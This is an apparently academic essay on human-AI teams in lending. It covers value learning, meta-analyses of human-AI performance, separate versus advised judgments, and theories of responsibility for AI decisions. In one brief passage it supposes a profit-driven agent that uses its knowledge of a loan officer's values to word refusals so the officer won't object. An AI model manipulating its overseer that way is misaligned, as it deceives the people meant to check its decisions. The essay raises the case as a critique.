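The assistance game has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing objectives as a possible extension, but do not work it out. Suppose the officer thinks wrongful refusals are worse, the manager thinks defaults are worse, and the agent knows this for certain. By the payoffs used earlier, approving the borderline application is worth +10 to the officer and −20 to the manager, while refusing is worth −10 and +5. If the officer's values get a weight of w and the manager's get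 1 − w, approving is worth 30w − 20 and refusing is worth 5 − 15w, so the agent should approve if w is above 5/9.

These are the same formulas as before, with w in place of p. But p represented the agent's uncertainty about a fact, which the agent could reduce by asking. The weight w represents how much each person's values should count, which the agent can't discover by watching either of them. Someone with authority over both people has to set it, or at least choose a procedure for settling such cases. The sum also assumes that ten points mean as much to the manager as to the officer.

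An agent that assumed the whole team had one set of values would not detect that the officer and the manager disagree. If the officer approved one borderline application and the manager refused another, the agent's belief in H1 would fall from 0.5 to 0.43, just as it would if one undecided person had made both decisions. It would do better to model each person's values separately and tell them that they disagree.

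Averaging might also discard useful differences. Hemmatian and colleagues report that diversity improves the performance of human groups up to a point, after which it causes friction. Research on groups of AI agents has found a similar pattern for diversity of values, with instability at the extremes. This pattern is still largely untested in mixed groups. But an officer who worries about wrongful refusals and a manager who worries about defaults will look for different mistakes, and the lender needs to find both kinds.

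The applicants' interests count in this calculation only as far as the officer or the manager cares about them, so an agent could serve the officer and the manager perfectly and still treat applicants badly.

### Knowing a value and holding it

Suppose the agent has learned exactly how bad the officer thinks a wrongful refusal is, and acts accordingly. It now gives weight to wrongful refusals when goals conflict, which is what having a value means in practice. But it takes that weight from the officer, so if the officer stops caring about wrongful refusals, the agent will stop giving them weight once it has seen enough decisions to detect the change.

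Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately give their robot one fixed aim, to serve the person. It treats everything it learns about coffee or staples as information about how to serve them. They contrast the robot with a human employee, who has desires of their own that the employer must manage with incentives. They argue that a mismatch between a machine's objective and what people want comes entirely from missing information, because if people could write down the right objective, they could program it in.

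This assumes that whoever builds the machine wants it to serve the person it works with. A lender could train an agent to maximise profit and also to predict what the officer cares about. Such an agent might know the officer's values perfectly and use that knowledge to word its refusals so that the officer wouldn't object. The poker agents had similar knowledge of their opponents and used it to win money from them.

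Knowing each other's values may be enough for people and AI systems to plan around each other. The officer can work with an agent that gives defaults a different weight, as long as the officer knows the weight and can overrule the result. A colleague who shared the officer's values would also object if the officer became careless about good applicants. An agent with fixed values of its own might object too, but it would be just as stubborn if those values were wrong, which is a reason to prefer an agent that defers. As a compromise, the lender could leave decisions to people but require the agent to report any group of applicants that it often refuses and that the officer has judged to be good risks after interviews. The agent would then have had to report the seasonal businesses even if the officer had stopped asking about them.

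## Do people and AI systems decide better together?

An officer and an AI agent can know each other's values well and still turn away good applicants. Whether the pair decides well depends on what we compare it with.

A team's performance can be compared with that of the person alone or with that of its best member alone. If the officer is right in 80% of cases without the system and in 83% with it, the system has helped. But if the system would have been right in 85% of cases by itself, involving the officer lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call beating the person alone "human augmentation" and beating both members "human-AI synergy". Hemmatian and colleagues use a definition of hybrid intelligence that also requires people and AI systems to do better together than either could separately.

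Where the law requires a person to decide, a lender mainly needs to know whether the system improves its loan officers' decisions. A lender that is allowed to use the system alone also needs to know whether its officers make the system's decisions worse.

Both comparisons require knowing the right answers. To learn whether its refusals were right, the lender in the example would first need to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. The lender's percentages in this section are made up and give defaults and wrongful refusals equal weight.

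### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 measured effects. To compare accuracy in one experiment with quality scores in another, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

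People working with AI systems did better on average than people working alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

Results varied widely around these averages. When people alone did better than the AI system alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system did better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One group of researchers tested two tasks using AI systems that were each right in 73% of cases. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right about 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, though they did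 not test this.

AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023, while people's abilities have changed little. If the pattern still holds, the AI system will be better than its human partner in more pairs in 2026, and more pairs will do worse than the system would alone.

In over 95% of the combinations, the AI system gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the negative average is weak evidence about other ways to divide the work. Only three experiments had the person and the system do parts of the task assigned in advance. Their average was positive, but three is too few to show much. Researchers also seem to have published favorable comparisons with the person alone more readily than unfavorable ones, so 0.64 may be too high.

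Explanations made no significant difference on average. This is a little surprising, since seeing the algorithm's rationale helped the loan evaluators in Wang, Zhang and Lu's field experiment. But the average covers many kinds of explanation, and some could easily work even if the average effect is not significant.

### Why the errors must differ

Suppose the officer and the system each decide whether to approve an application without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the lender accepts their decision. If they disagree, a second officer decides. The first officer is right in 80% of cases, the system in 85%, and the second officer in 80% of the disagreements.

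If the errors are independent, the group can reach the right decision in three ways: the officer and the system are both right, only the officer is right and the second officer agrees, or only the system is right and the second officer agrees with it. The total is

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.912, or about 91%.

That beats every member. But suppose the officer also gets wrong every case that the system gets wrong. They are then both wrong in 15% of cases and both right in 80%. They disagree only in the remaining 5%, where the officer alone is wrong, and the second officer corrects four-fifths of those. The group is right in

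0.80 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.84, or 84%.

The lender would now do slightly better with the system alone. The members are as accurate as before, but the procedure can't catch errors they both make.

If s is the share of cases in which both are wrong, they are both right in 0.65 + s of cases and disagree in 0.35 − 2s. The group's accuracy is then

(0.65 + s) + 0.8 × (0.35 − 2s) = 0.93 − 0.6s.

The group's accuracy falls below 85% only if s is above 13.3%, meaning the first officer shares about nine in ten of the system's errors. This calculation makes the procedure look safer than it is, because disagreements tend to involve hard cases and a second officer with the same training may well make the same mistakes as the first. Even if the first officer's errors and the system's are independent, the group beats the system only when the second officer is right in more than 59% of the disagreements.

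People's errors overlap a good deal. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, participants without AI help were right in 67.8% of cases. If three of them made independent errors, their majority vote would be right in 75.6%. When the researchers combined the participants' actual diagnoses into simulated committees, accuracy rose only to 70.5%, about a third of the possible gain.

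A machine may be a useful member of a group because it makes different mistakes from people. Zöller and colleagues, who studied joint human-AI diagnosis, found that people's decisions tend to resemble each other's more than they resemble a machine's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which names the procedure described above, cites this finding. In its own simulations, a machine somewhat less accurate than the people could still help the group more than another person would. The lender would probably gain more from a system trained on repayments than from one trained to imitate its past officers, which would copy their errors too.

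In *Tool and Trainer?*, AI help during diagnosis raised accuracy and cut the score for shared errors from 47.1 to 25.7, even though people who use the same AI system might be expected to start making the same mistakes.

### Advice or separate judgments

Most lenders would show the officer the recommendation before the decision, as the Zhejiang firm does. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with one that used separate judgments and a second person. They used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The arrangement with separate judgments did better in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

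The difference came from the one-third of cases in which the person and the system disagreed. When the system was right, people who saw its advice switched to it only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. A second person who had not seen the advice sided with the system in 71% of the cases where it was right, but opposed it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The gain from accepting more right answers still outweighed the loss from rejecting fewer wrong ones, because the systems were right in 77% of all cases.

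The table applies these rates to the lender and, in every row except the last, treats the first officer's unaided errors as independent of the system's.

| Arrangement | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80% |
| System alone | 85% |
| Officer sees the recommendation and reacts as people did in Berger and colleagues' data | 83% |
| Officer accepts every recommendation | 85% |
| Separate judgments; second officer does as well as the second people in Berger and colleagues' data | 86% |
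| Separate judgments; second officer is right in 80% of disagreements | 91% |
| The same, but the officer shares all of the system's errors | 84% |

Officers who receive advice do better than the person alone and worse than the system alone, which matches the average result that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Accepting every recommendation, as the tired officer does, raises accuracy from 83% to 85%, but a system that is right in 85% of all cases may be right in only half of those from seasonal businesses. The officer, who had heard why the income was uneven, was probably the better judge of these cases. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would have a reason to stop officers from correcting the system even where it needed correcting. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include the costs of different errors, and the lender would also need results for each group of applicants.

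Berger and colleagues' comparison is not quite fair, because their procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, while advice always needed only one. Some of the gain may come from the extra person, and a better test would also give the advised officer a colleague to consult. The researchers also assembled their groups from judgments that people had made alone. A real second officer would probably know that the case was in dispute, which might change the decision.

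Combining separate judgments also doesn't always beat the group's best member. In one set of hotel reviews, the system was right in 87% of cases and people in 51%, barely better than chance. If their errors were independent, the procedure would be right in about 70% of cases. A group with such a weak human judge should either leave the decision to the system or find a better judge. The procedure can help a lot when the first person is weak but a strong second person is available. The least accurate third of participants gained 17 points compared with AI advice when the second person came from the most accurate third. A lender could therefore reserve its senior officers for cases where the first officer and the system disagree.

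Other researchers, including Zöller and colleagues, use an algorithm to combine separate human and AI judgments, and it learns how much weight to give each. Learned weights may work better than a fixed rule, but they require past cases with known answers.

Keeping the judgments separate has a drawback too, because an officer who hasn't read the report can't ask the applicant about the debt it mentions. But exchanging views early can make a group's judgment worse. Hemmatian and colleagues describe research on human groups in which people who saw each other's estimates converged, but became less accurate and more confident. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion from the AI system, although its help was especially valuable for extremely rare diseases. The lender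 could show the officer the facts in the file before the interview but hold back the score. The officer would then write down a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation and its reasons. Recording the provisional and final decisions would also let the lender see how often the system's advice corrected the officer and how often it misled them.

### An AI agent in place of a colleague

A loan decision is a choice between fixed options. For tasks where people had to create something, such as a text or an image, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams had a small average gain over their best member working alone (g = 0.19). This gain was not clearly different from zero, but it was significantly better than the average effect for decision tasks.

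In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad.

People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people in human pairs. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text of their ads about 0.3 points higher, but the images about 0.1 points lower. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report.

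This suggests that an agent can replace a human colleague in some work without lowering its quality. The experiment doesn't test either yardstick, because nobody in it worked alone. Two people had to agree before they submitted an ad, so a person working alone might also have been faster than they were.

Ads made with the agent had more similar wording. This contrasts with the more varied errors in *Tool and Trainer?*, but writing an ad and diagnosing cancer are very different tasks. Lenders should measure how an agent affects their own decisions instead of assuming that it adds variety.

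Ju and Aral also found that sociable and emotional messages were associated with higher output in human pairs, but with lower output and worse ads in pairs with an agent. The messages may not have caused these differences, because participants chose how to talk.

### Feeling like a team

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* presents two questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on how much the work feels like teamwork. The researchers tested both on 409 people in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, for example that it was dependable, made its goals clear, and could use information the person shared. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), the person's own part ("I supported the agent") and the partner's part ("The agent supported me"). People rate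 each statement from 1 to 6.

In one of the studies, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a few hints from each other. Each student played with a person, with a program that followed rules taken from human play, and with a program that had learned its own, less predictable style.

| Partner | Cooperativity | Teaming | The person's own part |
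|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Program with human rules | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Program with learned style | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The scales clearly distinguish a partner whose moves make sense from one whose moves do not. The difference in teaming scores between the person and the rule-based program was not statistically significant. Before filling in the questionnaires, the students learned who or what their partner had been, so the scores may partly reflect their general opinions of people and programs.

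Participants rated their own contribution about equally high with every partner. The researchers suspect that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whatever happens, so they advise caution with this part of the scale. Officers may likewise believe they are actively checking the system in the busiest hours, whether or not they are.

The cooperativity scale could help the lender diagnose problems with its system. If officers say they can't predict or influence the system, the developers know where to start. But the researchers haven't yet established how scores relate to task performance and error rates. An officer might consider a system an excellent teammate because it never objects and always has an answer ready, yet still be approving its mistakes.

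The scales also can't show that a shared intention exists, since someone with a hallucinated partner, as in Searle's account, could presumably rate every statement 6. The researchers did not use the teaming scale in their study of drivers with Tesla's trip planner because they thought the planner had too little agency for real teaming. By that standard, the scale wouldn't suit the original lending system either, though it might suit an agent that prepares files with the officer.

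### Good results without shared intentions

In the calculation that gives 91%, neither the officer nor the system responds to the other. Bratman's conditions require partners to respond to each other as they act, so on his account the two aren't acting together, even though the group is very accurate. Two laboratory tests can improve a diagnosis in the same way without sharing an intention.

Poor results don't show that the members of a group aren't acting together, either. Stan and Ollie would still have been carrying the piano together if they had dropped it. Two loan officers with a joint commitment can do worse than the better of them would alone, perhaps because one is too polite to disagree.

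These results matter most for the engineers' claim that built-in teamwork improves the work. The experiments up to 2023 are a weak test of this claim, because most of the systems only gave advice and did not keep to a joint plan, report problems or help their partners. Ju and Aral's agent came closer, but it was compared with a human partner, not with a less cooperative agent. A direct test would compare how well people work with two equally able agents, only one of which follows rules of teamwork.

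The other three views are compatible with almost any of these numbers. Someone who calls the system an instrument will see separate judgments as a better way to use it, and someone who calls it a limited partner can say that good partners sometimes work apart. Berger and colleagues' groups reached accurate judgments without having any aims as a group, since their members had never met and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. So the accuracy of separate judgments doesn't show that the group is an agent, even though that accuracy belongs to the procedure and not to any member.

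Under this procedure, at least one person has supported every decision, which may reassure a lender that wants people to remain in charge. But that person may not be the one who met the applicant. If the first officer recommends approval after a half-hour interview, but the system and a second officer refuse the loan, the first officer may have to explain to the applicant a decision the officer disagrees with.

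## Can an AI system bear a share of the responsibility?

A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes it in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. By that standard, an officer who has to explain a refusal they opposed can't excuse it by saying that the computer decided. The Zhejiang firm went against this advice for more than two years by letting an AI system make its lending decisions alone. If the slide is right, someone else was accountable for those decisions, but it isn't obvious who.

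### Who meets the usual conditions

According to Goetze, philosophers typically hold that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. Many philosophers also require a responsible agent to act on reasons and answer for its acts. Kiener (2025) explains in *AI and Responsibility* that answering for an act means saying what seemed good about doing it, which goes beyond reporting causes or describing what happened, as an eyewitness would.

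The table applies these conditions to the wrongful refusals in the lending example. The reviewer is the manager who occasionally checked the officer's work.

| | Control | Knowledge | Acting on reasons and answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Produced the low scores but had no choice about how | Had data on income but no grasp of what a refusal does to an applicant | Can't do either; developers can retrain it, but nobody can persuade it |
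| Officer | Could change any refusal, with little time at peak hours | Heard why income was uneven, one applicant at a time | Can do both |
| Reviewer | Could have asked for a check on refusals | Saw only approvals and defaults, but could have noticed what was missing | Can do both |
| Developers | Chose the data, objective and tests, but not the individual refusals | Didn't know about the seasonal error, but could have tested for it | Can do both, but may not be able to explain a particular score |
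| Senior management | Set the workload, the objective and the review | Could easily have found out how little time officers had | Can do both, and can change the policy |

The lending system doesn't meet any of the conditions. Goetze points out that a student with no credit history can tell a human adviser that they are a student, while a computer can process only the inputs it is equipped to receive. The lending system had no way to process what applicants said about their quiet months. An AI agent built on a language model could process those explanations and respond to an officer's objections, so it would come closer to meeting the last condition.

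All the people meet the conditions to some extent, but none of them had both full control and full knowledge. According to Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a human reviewer of AI decisions must understand the proposed decision, know enough about how the system works, be able to consider the moral and legal issues, and have time to do so. The officer's report didn't show what had lowered the score, and the officer had too little time at peak hours. This partly excuses the officer, but not the managers who arranged the work this way.

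### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Someone who burns down their own house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Operators know from the specification what the machine will do, which gives them control over it.

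Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. Its manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which they lack if they can't predict its behavior.
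2. Some machines go on learning while they are in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict everything they will do.
3. People often can't supervise these machines closely enough to make up for this, because the machines are too fast, know more than their operators, or would cost too much to watch.
4. Therefore, nobody has enough control over some of the things these machines do, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

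Matthias adds that giving up such machines isn't a realistic option, because simpler ones can't handle tasks like traffic control and automated medical diagnosis.

The argument is weaker for the lending system than for the dog. If the system had finished learning before the lender installed it, the developers could have tested it on invented seasonal businesses. Matthias himself says that people can test a neural network by observing its outputs, even though they can't read what it has learned. An officer also saw every application. The argument applies better to an AI agent whose memories and model versions change while it is in use.

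Matthias argues that statistics can't close the responsibility gap, because knowing that 97% of elevators perform within 1% of their optimum doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't go wrong. But responsibility doesn't usually require a guarantee. If a lender knows that its system wrongly refuses one in 20 good applicants, it can decide whether to accept that error rate, and can answer for the decision.

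### Earlier choices and voluntary responsibility

An obvious reply is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Hart's sea captain, for example, chose to drink, even if he was then too drunk to steer. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting elevators without proper warnings, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for what a particular elevator did.

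The difference matters to applicants. A shop owner who is told "We should have tested the model" learns of a general failure, but not why her quiet February counted against her. Tracing still works well in the lending example, because the developers and managers made several poor choices before anyone applied for a loan. If all the earlier choices were reasonable, nobody is to blame under tracing and the harm is an accident. Köhler accepts this conclusion for instruments in general.

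Another reply is that people can take on responsibility they didn't already have. The standard example comes from Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. David Enoch argues that the driver isn't responsible straight after the accident but can, and should, make himself responsible by an act of will. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener similarly proposes that people in a suitable position can become responsible for harm caused by AI by declaring that they are. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. A lender that relied on this approach might also find that nobody volunteers, or that the person who volunteers is a nervous junior employee.

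Goetze avoids the second problem by arguing for a duty to take responsibility. Parents can't fully control their children, but we expect them to apologize for any harm their children cause, explain it and help put it right. Goetze calls the relationship behind this duty "moral entanglement" and thinks developers are entangled with a system through their professional roles, as are the bank employees who deploy and maintain it. In Goetze's view, they should explain the system's decisions, apologize for its mistakes and fix them, and replace it if they can't explain how it decides.

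This would give refused applicants much of what they need. The comparison with parents seems to fit less well for an employee who joined last week and maintains the database. The duty to apologize is better suited to those who can change or withdraw the system.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener now argues that there is no gap, because harm caused by AI usually leaves many people responsible, in the sense of answerable. On his account, people who caused or contributed to a harm are answerable for it if they had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. The lorry driver is answerable because all drivers have an obligation to avoid hitting people.

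Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason remains even when someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. Similarly, the driver failed to avoid the accident but can still do the next best thing, which includes acknowledging his part, explaining what happened, and assuring the family that he took care and respects their rights. His answer can be brief, since there may be little to explain, but it would be appalling for him to say that the death had nothing to do with him.

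Many people who develop and use AI have obligations of this kind. Engineers should build in safeguards, testers should try unusual cases, users should stay alert, and executives shouldn't let commercial goals displace safety. At the lender, the developers, the officer, the reviewer and senior management could all be answerable for the same refusal.

Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Voluntary responsibility now has a more modest role, because those who step forward were already answerable. By volunteering, they give others permission to hold them in particular answerable, which removes the injustice of singling them out.

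The dilemma seems less serious than Kiener suggests. He himself says that it may be appropriate to ask those with more responsibility first. It would be reasonable, not arbitrary, for a refused applicant to start with whoever can open the file and change the decision.

A defender of the gap can also object that being answerable isn't the same as deserving blame, so nobody may deserve blame even if everyone owes an answer. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something needed is missing, and that it is unclear why we would still need blame once people reliably answered for harm. Blame may still be appropriate if their answers reveal a fault. Kiener's reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute Matthias, since both could be right about a carefully tested system that does unforeseeable harm. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise locate the problem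 in how people think about responsibility rather than in the technology.

### Shares and full responsibility

Michael Zimmerman, a philosopher whom Kiener follows here, argues that someone can be *fully* responsible without being *solely* responsible, because the presence of other wrongdoers is no excuse. On this view, if four people at the lender contributed to a refusal, each could bear full responsibility for it rather than a quarter.

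If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death. The case is harder if it took both bullets, since each assassin only contributed. Sara Bernstein argues that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution. Kiener objects that she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. A death can't be divided into parts, so each assassin is responsible for the whole death.

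Kiener accepts that contributions can differ in degree, but he holds that people either are answerable or aren't, so a larger contribution can do no more than strengthen the obligation to answer. It is also unclear how to measure contributions. If causing means transferring energy, each assassin contributes more when one bullet would have been enough, but if it means making a difference, each contributes more when both bullets are needed.

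A refusal can't be divided either, so the officer can't apologize only for the half that came from failing to speak up and leave the other half to the developers. But compensation can be divided. If the lender paid an applicant 10,000 yuan, it could recover some of that from an outside developer. The developer's payment would reduce the lender's cost by the same amount, but the officer would still owe the applicant the same explanation.

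### A score for causal contribution

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how much an outcome depended on each of its causes. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. The cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k),

and anything that wasn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six scores 1.

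Suppose the loan committee of an officer, a manager and an AI system decides by majority vote.

| Vote to refuse | Other votes that must change (k) | Score for each vote to refuse | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 2–1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

After a 3–0 refusal, one other member would have to switch before a single vote could change the outcome. After a 2–1 refusal, changing either vote to refuse would have changed the outcome, and the vote to approve scores 0. The scores don't add up to one, so they aren't shares of a total. They would also be a poor guide to blame, because two members who wanted to refuse a loan unfairly could halve their scores by persuading the third to join them.

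The AI system gets the same score as a person who votes the same way, but a coin tossed in its place would get that score too. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they consider necessary for moral questions. The AI system's 1/2 therefore measures its causal contribution and does not assign it blame. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that the measure applies to events rather than to individuals or groups, but could also be used for groups.

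Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect its action to have, given what it knows. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The officer's decision to let a refusal stand counts as 1 if the applicant was qualified, which would make the refusal wrongful, and 0 otherwise. If the officer had only the low score and put the chance that the applicant was qualified at 30%, the degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. If the interview raised the officer's estimate to 80%, the degree of blame is 0.8. Chockler and Halpern add that what people should have known may matter more than what they did know, so an officer who was too tired to listen could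 still have a degree of blame of 0.8. A programmer could put the AI system's own probabilities into the formula, but the result would leave out its intentions, if it has any.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead compare a mixed system with people deciding alone. They define the degree of blameworthiness as the amount by which using the AI system raises the chance of a bad outcome, or zero if it doesn't raise it, and reduce this score if the system makes decisions cheaper. In the made-up figures used earlier, advice cut an officer's errors from 20% to 17%, so the score is zero. But if it raised errors on seasonal businesses from 15% to 40%, the score for those businesses would be 0.25 before any reduction for cost. A lender that calculated only the overall score would miss this increase in errors.

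Qi and colleagues also propose rules for assigning responsibility for a single mistake when a system decides the clear cases itself and flags uncertain ones for a person. If a person deciding alone would have avoided the mistake, the AI system and whoever designed the flagging are responsible. If the person would have made it too, the person is responsible for flagged cases, and the AI system and the designer are responsible for the rest. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure, these rules assign responsibility to the machine, but Qi and colleagues don't show that it can understand or answer for anything. The rules are more useful for finding which component to fix than for deciding who is responsible. Taken literally, they would also excuse an officer who would have approved a seasonal business if deciding alone but let a flagged refusal stand.

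### The case for giving the machine a share

Strasser, who helped to propose the AI-stance, argues that some future machines could bear moral responsibility themselves. She starts by comparing adults with children. When an adult and a child do something together, we consider the adult more responsible because adults can usually foresee more, choose from more options and step in more often. Established rules, such as that parents are responsible for their children, usually reflect these abilities.

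Under current rules, all machines count as tools, so only people are held responsible. Strasser thinks a machine would sometimes deserve the larger share of responsibility if we judged by abilities alone, because it may process more data than its human partner, react faster, and behave in ways the person can't anticipate. Strasser gives the example of a driving lesson in which an assistance system replaces the instructor. When a human instructor fails to step in, we hold the instructor more responsible than the learner. If the system could judge and control the situation as well as a human instructor, it is unclear why we should treat it differently.

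Her proposal wouldn't cover the original lending system. She counts a system that only gives advice as a tool, because a person makes the final decision, and she thinks tools can bear only causal responsibility. An AI agent that could halt a payment, and that the officer could halt in turn, would fit her proposal better.

The weak point is the step from ability to responsibility. A storm can be stronger and less predictable than a sailor expects, which may excuse the sailor but doesn't shift any blame to the storm. Strasser would reply that a storm has no agency, while she assumes that the machine has minimal moral agency, which doesn't require consciousness. But then the argument rests mainly on that assumption, and the machine's speed and memory add little support. The more a machine outperforms the people around it without understanding what it does, the more reason there is to question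 those who put it in charge.

Strasser herself raises two further difficulties. The first is that blame usually has consequences, but nobody knows how to punish something that can't suffer. She suggests liability insurance as a temporary solution. That could compensate a refused applicant, though a person or company would have to pay the premiums. The second is that the machine seems to be a partner only during the interaction and to become a tool again when someone switches it off, while human partners can still answer for the result the next day.

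### Systems that fit neither model

In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues doubt that the usual ways of assigning responsibility work for large mixed networks. Their most extreme example is a brain–computer interface that links a person's brain to a language model, with feedback in both directions. In such a network, the outcome may arise from the interaction between the parts, so that nobody can trace it to any one of them.

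Responsibility in a mixed group can be modelled as individual or collective. Individual responsibility roughly requires the usual conditions of control and knowledge. Collective responsibility usually requires that all the members know they belong to the group and identify with it, intend the outcome as that group, and contribute to it. An AI component may contribute without identifying with the group or intending the outcome in this way, while the people may not know enough to be individually responsible.

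Lyreskog and colleagues therefore recommend a relational approach, which asks what one party owes another. They put most weight on duties for the future, in the form "P owes it to Q to see to it that X." For example, the developers might owe it to applicants to see to it that the system handles seasonal income properly. This focus helps improve a network, but applicants the lender has already refused also have a claim about the past.

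The claim that these systems fit neither model depends on a narrow model of collective responsibility. List's theory of group agents doesn't require every part of a company to intend the outcome, so it can cover a lender that uses AI. The lending example also isn't complex in the relevant sense, because an inquiry could trace the refusals to a skewed score, a tired officer and a poor review.

### A duty to justify

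Buddeberg also wants to look beyond past faults, but regards shared responsibility as something that only people can bear. Responsible people must justify their actions to everyone affected, with reasons that others can understand. They must give those reasons when asked afterwards, and must act in ways they could justify from the start. If nobody understands why an AI system reached a result, the person working with it can't justify that result and can, at best, explain why people decided to use the system.

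Buddeberg draws on two philosophers. The first, Karl-Otto Apel, held that all members of a community share a responsibility that they have before anyone assigns them a particular job. It includes discovering problems, discussing them and making sure that someone has the task of solving them. In the lending example, nobody had the task of asking whether the refusals were fair. On Apel's view, everyone there shared some responsibility for noticing this.

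Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshops, argued that everyone who contributes to an unjust system or benefits from it shares a responsibility to change it. How much each should do depends on their position and power. Buddeberg applies this to AI and discusses the people who label training data in East Africa and South-East Asia, often for very low pay on short contracts. A lender that checked only whether its scores were accurate would overlook these workers.

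Young included the victims of injustice among those who share responsibility, because they know what is happening and have a strong motive to change it. In the lending example, refused applicants exposed the error by complaining after they had repaid loans elsewhere. They may have had a reason to speak up, but it would be unfair to blame any who didn't.

Such a wide responsibility can easily become nobody's job. Buddeberg doesn't intend it to replace individual responsibility, and Apel's version includes making sure people are given specific tasks. At the lender, this could mean giving someone the job of reviewing refusals, and the time and authority to reverse them.

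### What a responsible machine would need

Buddeberg says that most philosophers currently deny that AI systems can be responsible, because the systems lack freedom, higher-level intentionality (roughly, thoughts about thoughts) and the ability to act on reasons. Porter and colleagues similarly argued that the systems can't choose to act otherwise. This argument about freedom is less decisive than it looks. Matthias takes his notion of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and sets aside whether the world is deterministic. If people can be responsible even though their choices have causes, a machine can't be ruled out just because its choices have causes.

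A more demanding test is whether the machine understands criticism and acts on it. It would need to understand how a wrongful refusal affects an applicant, recognize that it had treated her unfairly, and treat the next seasonal business differently for that reason. It would also need to last long enough to answer for what it did. An AI agent can already write a good apology, but on Kiener's account, an answerable person also gives an assurance about shared values. The agent's assurance would mean little if its developers replaced the model the following week.

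Some philosophers set lower standards. Strasser cites Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who count artificial systems as morally accountable if they interact with their surroundings, have some autonomy and can adapt. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish several grades of moral agent by their autonomy and sensitivity to values. By these standards, some present AI agents may qualify for a limited kind of moral agency. But they probably could not give applicants what they need from a responsible party, and Goetze was confident that no existing computer system had the capacities for full moral agency.

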